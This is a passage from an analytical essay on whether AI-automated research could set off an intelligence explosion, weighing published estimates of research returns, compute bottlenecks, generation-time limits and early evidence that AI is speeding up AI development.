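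Thorstad also cites these results as a reason to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. Besides Moore's law, he cites the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, which fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. One cause of the decline is the need to master a large body of existing knowledge, which he allows AI might do better than people. But he argues that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, regardless of who works on them. Even a slow decline in productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

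Thorstad is right that a new kind of researcher would not bring the easy discoveries back. But he also notes that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces, and in a feedback loop the amount isn't fixed. Take Moore's law again. An 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, means that each doubling needed about 14% more research than the last. Suppose that programs had done this research on the chips they were designing, and that twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research. With every doubling, the work would have become 14% harder and the workforce 100% larger, so each doubling would have taken only 57% as long as the one before. Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns would have been an explosion. (This assumes that better chips require only thinking, when they also require factories and experiments.)

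### From Jones's equation to r

Most recent work on this question starts from Jones's model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, progress less than doubles because they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a constant research effort would produce constant percentage growth, but if β is above 0, the same effort produces a smaller percentage as A rises.

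In this model, human research can sustain exponential growth in a technology only if research effort also grows exponentially. When λ is 1, the technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2. Research effort grew by about 7% a year, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 35%, the growth rate of the transistor count (with continuous compounding). The long exponential trend in chips therefore depended on spending that also grew exponentially.

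Their estimate of β is 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and at least 4.5 for corn yields, so chip research has much milder diminishing returns than either. Its productivity fell so fast because companies kept expanding the research so quickly. A feedback loop depends on how much productivity falls per doubling of the technology, so the eighteenfold fall is weaker evidence against one than it sounds.

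Now let AI supply the research effort, and let A be its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If C is the compute that runs AI researchers, the total amount of AI labor is

L = CA

Ord shows what happens when this goes into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the general formula dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, since β is always above 0. The returns to research are

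r = λ/β

so r is above 1 exactly when growth is hyperbolic. The definition in terms of doublings follows from the original equation. If there is no duplicated effort, A rises in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, so doubling the total research done so far doubles A 1/β times.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is different from the usual r. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values otherwise differ. With λ at 1 and the β of Moore's law, the usual r is 5 and Ord's is 1.8.

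Exponential growth is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown in this model. Ord mentions that economists call it a "knife-edge" solution because it requires r to be exactly 1. A past exponential trend, which came from growing human effort, does not imply that growth would stay exponential once AI supplied the effort.

### Three values of r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, duplicates no effort, and takes 12 months to double its efficiency the first time. Each later doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as much AI labor is available to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

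| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | 2.38 times | 2 times | 1.78 times |
| Time needed, compared with the last doubling | 1.19 times | the same | 0.89 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

At r = 1.2, the tenth doubling needs 181 times as much research as the first, which is the compounding difficulty Thorstad describes. But by then there is 512 times as much AI labor, so the doubling takes about a third as long as the first. The infinite series of doublings would fit into just over nine years, although something would stop the process before then. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, each doubling would take half as long as the last, which is Yudkowsky's speed explosion.

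Efficiency can still grow a great deal when r is below 1. At r = 0.8, it rises a thousandfold in 25 years, though each doubling takes longer than the last.

An r above 1 does not guarantee a sudden explosion, because duplicated effort makes the acceleration more gradual for any given r. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume in their central case that doubling AI labor speeds up progress by only about 23%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and also need compute for experiments. With this assumption and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 29 years instead of nine.

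The starting speed can matter more. Davidson and Houlden begin with AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess this would make software progress 8 times as fast as its recent speed, within a range of 2 to 32. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute. Even if r were exactly 1 and progress stayed at the eightfold speed, one year would bring eight years' worth of software progress, equal to four years of recent AI progress overall.

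In their simulations, r varies, and it falls as software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the compute needed for a given result halved every 9 months while the number of researchers doubled every 12, r would be 12/9, or 1.33.

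In a 2024 survey of methods, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this kind of analysis to chess programs and to computer vision, among other fields. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson then argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for language models and computer vision in the same year. Tadepalli compares these results with his own:

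| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several fields, divided by growth in inputs | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
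| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one central value is below 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The ranges also mean different things. The one for chess is a statistical confidence interval, while Davidson and Houlden's runs from a third of their best guess to three times that guess.

How they reached that guess shows how much judgment is involved. They started from a value of about 1.4 for computer vision, which came from the work of Erdil and colleagues, and adjusted it five times:

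1. More efficient training also allows developers to train more capable models. They judged that one doubling of training efficiency was worth about two doublings of the number of AI researchers, which raised r to 2.8.
2. Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by fine-tuning. This raised r to 4.
3. Compute for experiments has been growing, but would not grow in their scenario. This lowered r to 3.
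4. Larger computers have repeatedly made new algorithms worthwhile, and with fixed hardware that would stop. An estimate by OpenAI that partly allows for this has efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every 9, which lowered r to 1.7.
5. Returns will probably worsen before AI can do all the research, which left r at 1.2.

The first step relies on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested that a doubling of training efficiency was worth 1.7 doublings of researchers, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 instead of 2, with the other steps unchanged, their result would have been about 1.0. With 2.5, it would have been 1.5. Their central prediction of acceleration therefore depends on how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

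### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple model also assumes that AI can do every part of AI research, an assumption Tadepalli drops. In his model, advances in AI technology improve both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

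Efficiency alone can't keep progress accelerating. Suppose that every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions and that AI can do 90% of the work. Even if AI labor became free and unlimited, people would still have to do the other tenth, and total output would rise only tenfold if they all concentrated on it. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the limit is higher, at about 370 times on Tadepalli's central assumption. But even that limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

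Capability alone isn't enough either. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 1,000 more, its research capacity can't exceed 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do. Automating more tasks spreads the same AI labor more thinly, and only greater efficiency increases the amount of that labor.

Tadepalli derives a separate condition for each kind of progress:

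efficiency: r_E = λη/β > 1

capability: r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here, a 1% rise in the technology level raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of human-only tasks by μ%. σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, from 0 for fixed proportions up to nearly 1. The efficiency returns, r_E, are the familiar r. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles. The lower of r_E and r_C determines long-run growth. If it is above 1, growth accelerates towards a mathematical singularity, and if it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.

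He estimates that AI efficiency, the work AI does per unit of compute, grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that an AI model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He uses 96 METR tasks that people had completed to estimate how research time is divided between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that still requires people, leaving 40% after one doubling and 16% after two. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Because his scenario holds compute fixed, Tadepalli counts only the 46% of that growth that he attributes to better software. The resulting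 capability returns are 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 (an explosion) | | | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations in which both conditions held. It depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He has greater confidence in his finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Returns to efficiency were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

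The rate of efficiency progress is also where his sources disagree most. He combines four, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. Dividing each one separately by his figure for staff growth gives very different returns:

| Source of efficiency estimate | Growth per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run AI at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
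| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of computing | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last figure comes from a study that retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. Nearly all the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Tadepalli's scenario has fixed compute, so developers might not find many more gains of that kind. If the lowest figure applies there, software alone will not drive an explosion. But that figure covers training, whereas he needs to know how much compute it takes to run AI researchers. The first source measures that directly, though only from a small number of openly available models over about a year and a half.

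The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli counts staff, but mentions an alternative that includes the compute used for experiments. That input has grown faster, so using it would lower the central estimate of the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

His capability returns look safer but depend on a stronger assumption. If AI models remain poor at judging results or choosing research questions, as METR's latest tests suggest they are now, a longer time horizon on programming tasks won't automate that work. The share of tasks only humans can do would then stop shrinking, and the capability condition would eventually fail. Even the estimate for ordinary tasks relies on little data, since only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours and none took more than 18.5.

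Tadepalli lists other limitations of the model. It includes compute only as a way to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't slow them down. The data on efficiency and staff cover different periods. The model also never reaches full automation, because some human-only tasks always remain, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over all the research. And it doesn't separately represent AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to investigate, which other forecasters expect to be a major cause of acceleration.

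### More labor or more intelligence?

Most of these models describe growth in AI's efficiency or in the amount of work it does. If r is 1.2 and efficiency doubles ten times, the same compute can run 1,024 times as many copies of an AI researcher. This is Ord's labor explosion, in which every copy may be no more intelligent than the first.

Ord's view that such models give a lower bound is reasonable if AI can already do research as well as people. But in Tadepalli's model, if some of the work still requires people, cheaper AI labor soon stops helping, and the labor explosion may not happen either.

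Davidson and Houlden include gains in capability, but they convert them into an equivalent number of researchers. If a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling of software. This makes the equations manageable, but the result no longer shows how much of the growth is in intelligence.

They convert it back using a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He suggests that a millionfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Starting from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, that would give 30 million "superintelligent" researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses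 a typical one.

They derive the figure of three from rankings. A typical expert at a leading AI company might be about the thousandth best in the world, so going from typical to best improves rank by a factor of a thousand. Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute would improve rank by a factor of 100 million, which is 2.7 steps of that size. But nobody can rank higher than first, so above the best human the calculation extends the scale beyond the people it ranks. This makes it much weaker evidence than the data on efficiency.

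Tadepalli's capability measure covers only tasks that people can do, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence. If AI does one of these tasks better than any person, he counts that as higher efficiency, as though the AI had done ordinary work with fewer resources. His model could therefore produce an explosion in research output without showing whether any machine had become far more intelligent than people.

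An explosion in AI research labor could still lead to an explosion in intelligence, even if designs for more intelligent machines were very hard to find. Suppose that a fixed share of the AI researchers works on intelligence, and that each further step needs ten times as much cumulative research as the last. At r = 1.2, cumulative research grows tenfold in about four doublings of efficiency, so each step takes about four doublings. If the first doubling takes 12 months, as before, the first step takes 41 months, the second 26 and the third 16. The steps in intelligence would therefore come faster and faster. The argument would fail if a step required an insight that no number of such researchers could reach, or an experiment that they did not have the compute to run.

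## What could slow or stop the feedback loop?

The feedback loop will slow down if AI can't speed up some essential part of AI research. The most likely bottleneck is running experiments, which takes compute as well as ideas, but the available data don't settle how much this would limit progress. Each turn of the loop also takes time, and unless that time shrinks towards zero, growth can't become infinite by a finite date, although it can still be extremely fast. Machine intelligence can't grow forever, but there is little evidence that it will stop growing near the human level.

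### The slowest part of the work

Economic growth may depend less on what people have become good at than on what is essential and hard to improve. Economists call this idea Baumol's cost disease, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient because thermodynamics limits how much heat an engine can turn into work. Aghion and colleagues point out that economic growth has not accelerated despite the gains in computing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls such obstacles "weak links". People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

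Thorstad relies on the tenfold limit from the previous section, which applies whenever AI can't speed up one-tenth of a job. More generally, if s is the share of the time that doesn't speed up, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

If s is 0.1, doing the rest of the work ten times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster. Doing it a hundred times faster makes the project 9.2 times faster, and doing it a million times faster still makes the project slightly less than ten times faster.

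Thorstad writes in one place that a bottleneck would slow recursive self-improvement, and in another that it would halt an intelligence explosion. Both can be true, because a bottleneck can end the acceleration without ending progress. Suppose people would need 12 months for the next doubling of AI efficiency, r is 1.2, and AI makes research ten times faster, but a bottleneck prevents any further speedup. The next doubling takes 1.2 months, but each later doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, so the fifth takes 12 months. Efficiency rises 16-fold in the first 14 months, and then progress is back at its old pace and still slowing.

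This result depends on the slow tenth staying the same size. If AI learned to do half of it, the limit would rise from ten to twenty. That is why Tadepalli's model requires the share of tasks that only people can do to keep shrinking.

Aghion and colleagues also describe a bottleneck that comes from incentives. Suppose each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second step that requires people. As machines get faster at the first step, new products displace old ones sooner, so a company earns less from paying people to do the second step. If innovations followed one another with no delay, the earnings from human research would fall to zero and innovation would taper off.

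In another of their examples, AI improves itself without limit at cognitive tasks, but the economy also needs physical work. Output explodes too if the AI can keep finding ways to improve the physical work. If physical productivity has a firm limit, intelligence could explode without output exploding.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could run short in AI research, including human labor, data, and the compute for training models, running AI researchers, and carrying out experiments. The main dispute is about experiments. Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they have to test it.

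The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between compute and researchers. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and enough researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research with a fixed amount of compute has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. In the formula that economists usually use, this maximum is

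(1/α)^(σ/(1 − σ))

times the starting speed, where α is the weight of compute in the research at the start.

| σ | Maximum speed if α is one-half | Maximum speed if α is one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 215 times |
| 5/6 (0.83) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 10/11 (0.91) | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Thorstad's tenfold limit comes from the first row, with α at one-tenth. It assumes that each part of the work takes a fixed amount of effort. If researchers could partly replace slow experiments with better-chosen ones, the limit could be far higher, even if the slow part started with the same weight.

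Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of AI chips and the amount of compute used for research.

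Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs them in nearly fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. The estimate of σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when relative wages rise by 1%.

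In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, so the two inputs are strong substitutes. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so it counts how many such experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rose.

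The two versions disagree because one prices companies' spending per unit of compute and the other prices the same spending per near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if they were using it in place of people. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share on experiments even as experiments become more expensive, they probably can't replace them with more people.

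In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then have caused an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the nearly perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is no evidence that this version is right.

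The baseline result is not very robust either. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89, which would make the two inputs weak complements. If α is one-half, research could then become at most about 300 times faster. The data are compatible with no ceiling, a very high one, or one that companies have already reached.

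### The case for an explosion in software alone

People who expect an explosion without additional hardware have to explain why a shortage of compute would not prevent it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation, in response to an argument by Epoch AI. Epoch took a σ of 0.7 from a study of labor and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that if the same value applied to AI research, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

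Forethought objects that factories are a poor guide. The studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers more intelligent. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize their work around whatever is plentiful, which fast AI researchers might do within weeks.

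Another reply is that researchers can run the experiments they need without more compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because companies use the savings to train more capable models. Forethought responds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, which meant the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments.

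This is good but not conclusive evidence against complete dependence on large experiments, because the numbers of researchers and smaller experiments rose during the same years and could have made up for the loss. But if they did, large experiments have substitutes, which contradicts Whitfill and Wu's second version.

Forethought also argues that AI companies need only one way around the shortage. They might learn enough from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early or improve the software around a model without retraining it. Finally, Forethought argues that a low σ would mean that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, which it finds hard to believe. This is a judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a skeptic could accept the low limit.

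Forethought's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. With α at one-half, the choice between those values makes only a modest difference to the speed of research at first. A hundred times as much labor would make research 10 times as fast if σ were 1 and 6 times as fast if it were 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labor, research would be 316 times as fast if σ were 1 and 20 times as fast if it were 0.83. A shortage of compute would therefore be more likely to end a software explosion than to prevent one. Forethought very tentatively puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at between 10% and 40%.

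These arguments make the manufacturing estimate a weak reason to rule out an explosion, but they don't include a measurement from AI research that could replace it. Whitfill and Wu's results are too uncertain to replace it either.

### How long does each turn of the loop take?

A new AI system can't contribute to further improvement until someone has designed, trained and tested it. Most models of the loop leave out this delay and treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord shows that the delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

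The solution to the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, is a hyperbola that reaches infinity after one year. If each turn of the loop instead takes a year and adds A² to the current level, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than 3 million after five. This growth is super-exponential, but A is finite at every date. A rule that added more per turn would not change this, because only a finite number of turns fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

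The same holds if the turns get shorter but never shorter than some minimum. Ord's theorem states exactly when growth has a mathematical singularity. There are two conditions:

1. The lengths of all the turns, added together, come to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the turns, added together, exceed every finite level.

A singularity requires all the turns to fit into a finite time and the gains to add up without limit, and meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If the lengths fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, all the turns fit into about 101 years. A then reaches infinity in that time even if the gains are only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

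Ord illustrates the theorem with a model he credits to Solomonoff. It has the same sequence as Yudkowsky's speed explosion, in which computer speed doubles after two years, then one year, then half a year and so on, reaching infinity after four years. Each turn of the loop only doubles the speed, so growth reaches infinity only because the time each turn takes shrinks towards zero.

A minimum length for each turn of the loop changes the outcome, as shown in the table, which gives the computers' speed as a multiple of their starting speed.

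| Years | No minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | no value | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | no value | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | no value | 8,192 | 32 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, growth follows Solomonoff's sequence for almost four years and then becomes exponential, with a doubling every three months. That rules out the singularity, but a 16-fold increase every year would still be an explosion by most standards.

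The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many turns of the feedback loop can fit into a finite time even if machine speed doesn't double with each generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first turn takes two years, all the turns together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit.

Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, rising more than a thousandfold in the first year, but it would never reach infinity. To tell whether a singularity was possible, we would need to know how far generation times could fall. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report these times.

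He thinks it very unlikely that they can fall to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones also made progress.

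### From human speed to machine speed

If each turn of the loop brings the same percentage gain, and the time per turn falls to some minimum, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the turns get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once AI does all the work and the turns can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

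Suppose that each turn of the loop brings a gain of 10%, and that the length of a turn falls from six months to one week. Growth would accelerate from 21% a year to about 142-fold a year, then stay at that rate until it neared the ceiling. Someone who saw only the acceleration might fit a hyperbola to it and predict that growth would become infinite, when it had only moved from one exponential rate to a faster one. Hanson similarly describes economic history as a series of exponential eras.

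The fast exponential phase depends on the gain per turn staying at 10%. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, growth at machine speed would be linear. If ideas became harder to find faster than AI labor increased, the gains would shrink and growth would slow before it reached any ceiling. Ord's phases show how a limit on generation time affects growth, not whether AI research will stay productive enough to keep the percentage gains constant.

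Ord stresses that growth without a singularity can still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, society would face ten years' worth of AI progress every year.

### Energy, chips and training data

Thorstad argues that self-improving AI will run into physical limits, as Moore's law has. Smaller transistors have packed more computation into each chip, but they have also increased the energy passing through it, and too much energy makes a chip overheat. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't keep shrinking for much longer. Even where engineers can get around such limits, mining materials, building factories and generating electricity take time.

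These hardware limits would end Kurzweil's trend, but not necessarily a software explosion, which by definition uses a fixed stock of chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the software loop as one of three feedback loops. AI might also relieve a shortage of compute by designing better chips or the tools for making them, but each cycle of those loops would take longer.

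Software has its own limits. Thorstad notes that computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time and may be approaching the best possible performance. For some problems, the limit is known. Mathematicians have proved that any method of sorting a list by comparing its items needs a minimum number of comparisons, and good methods are already close to that minimum. Nobody has found such a limit for learning to do AI research, so we can infer little from the age of the field about how much room for improvement remains.

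Training data might run out sooner. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an online essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues that most human knowledge is in books and on the internet, and that AI companies already use a large share of it. Recording people's daily lives would add little. Simulations can produce unlimited data for chess or Go, but a simulation of the real world is only as good as the assumptions people build into it. Once AI has learned what people already know, it would have to make new discoveries, many of which require slow experiments.

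In a separate analysis of the role of data, Forethought replies that progress in software means getting the same results from less data as well as less compute, so a software explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data. It accepts that data will slow the explosion in other ways. Companies can now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. AI also learned existing methods from millions of tutorials and programs, which won't be available for new methods.

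Forethought argues that these handicaps will lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress will still accelerate. For example, if successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each takes 50% longer, they will take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the one before. This is correct if the proportion stays constant, but that is an assumption. If the number by which the handicaps multiply a step's length grew by 40% with every step, each step would take 5% longer than the last and progress would slow down.

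Forethought concedes that a shortage of compute could be a more serious problem, because of the efficiency gains that depend on scale. If software would improve half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r would also be halved, which could prevent an explosion. All the central estimates of r for efficiency in the previous section would then fall below 1. (Davidson and Houlden's estimate already includes an allowance for this effect, so halving it would partly count the problem twice.)

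### Does growth have to end near the human level?

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* claims that growth must end, and predicts that it will hit limits when AI reaches human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. The best AI would then resemble a very intelligent person who remembered everything people know. The essay argues that exponential growth requires an absence of constraints, so a single constraint is enough to stop it. But a limited number of doublings requires only that no constraint takes effect before they are complete. World population also stopped growing hyperbolically, but that doesn't show how far something else can grow.

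The human brain is weak evidence that intelligence has a ceiling at the human level. Readers of the essay pointed out that neurons fire only about 1 to 100 times a second, far more slowly than computer chips operate, and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Machines have neither restriction. A brain runs on 12 watts by the neuroscientist's own figure, so one megawatt could power about 80,000 machines that efficient. Energy might limit how many such machines the world could run, but it doesn't explain why none of them could be more intelligent than a person. In chess and Go, where experience is easy to generate and winning is easy to recognize, programs passed the best people and kept improving.

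Readers also argued that better learning algorithms must be possible, because people learn from far less text than AI models need. The neuroscientist replied that the brain may inherit much of its learning from evolution. That is a fair objection to this evidence, but it doesn't affect the points about speed and size.

The essay is more convincing about unpredictability. A much more intelligent system still couldn't forecast the weather far ahead, because small errors in its knowledge of the present would grow too quickly. Ord expects even a perfect reasoner to need experiments and to fail at some predictions. This limits what intelligence can achieve, but it doesn't show that machines would achieve no more than people.

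An explosion could also stop well below the physical limits. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network far worse than the best learning system. The first AI to improve itself might have weaknesses that its successors never overcome. Explosions that start from different systems might therefore end at different levels.

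The evidence supports the claim that growth must end, because energy, matter and the number of possible improvements are all finite. But nobody knows where the ceilings lie, so the evidence doesn't support a general ceiling near the human level or show that there is room for the many orders of magnitude of growth in Thorstad's definition of the singularity hypothesis. A stall near the human level is most plausible for work such as choosing research directions, where AI has learned mainly from human examples and can't quickly tell whether it has done better.

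## Is AI already accelerating its own development?

AI systems now do much of the research work at the leading AI companies, and METR's investigation of Anthropic is fairly good evidence that this has sped up progress there. But the most careful estimate so far puts the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, at a little over half the strength needed for progress to keep accelerating if the companies stopped adding chips and people. The numbers behind this estimate are rough, and the loop seems to be getting stronger.

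### What would count as evidence?

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover research done almost entirely by people with some help from AI, research done entirely by AI, and everything in between, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but we can infer very little from that about whether an explosion will follow.

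To show that AI is accelerating its own development, we would need to know how fast a company would have progressed with the same people and chips but without AI's help. Nobody can observe this directly, so investigators can only check whether progress has sped up and try to rule out other causes, such as growth in staff or compute.

AI models that do research also use compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds these models far more useful than before. But it also means that much more compute went into running them, so any resulting speed-up in research did not come only from better AI.

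The same paper defines self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. Progress can become faster without meeting this definition. Suppose the ECI had been rising by 15 points a year and AI assistance doubled this to 30. If the pace then stayed at 30, the index would still rise in a straight line, and the time horizon would still grow exponentially, with half the doubling time. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising while the company's staff and compute stayed the same.

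The companies don't publish figures that answer these questions directly. Tadepalli notes that each reports different statistics, with no agreed yardstick for research automation.

### How much of the work AI does

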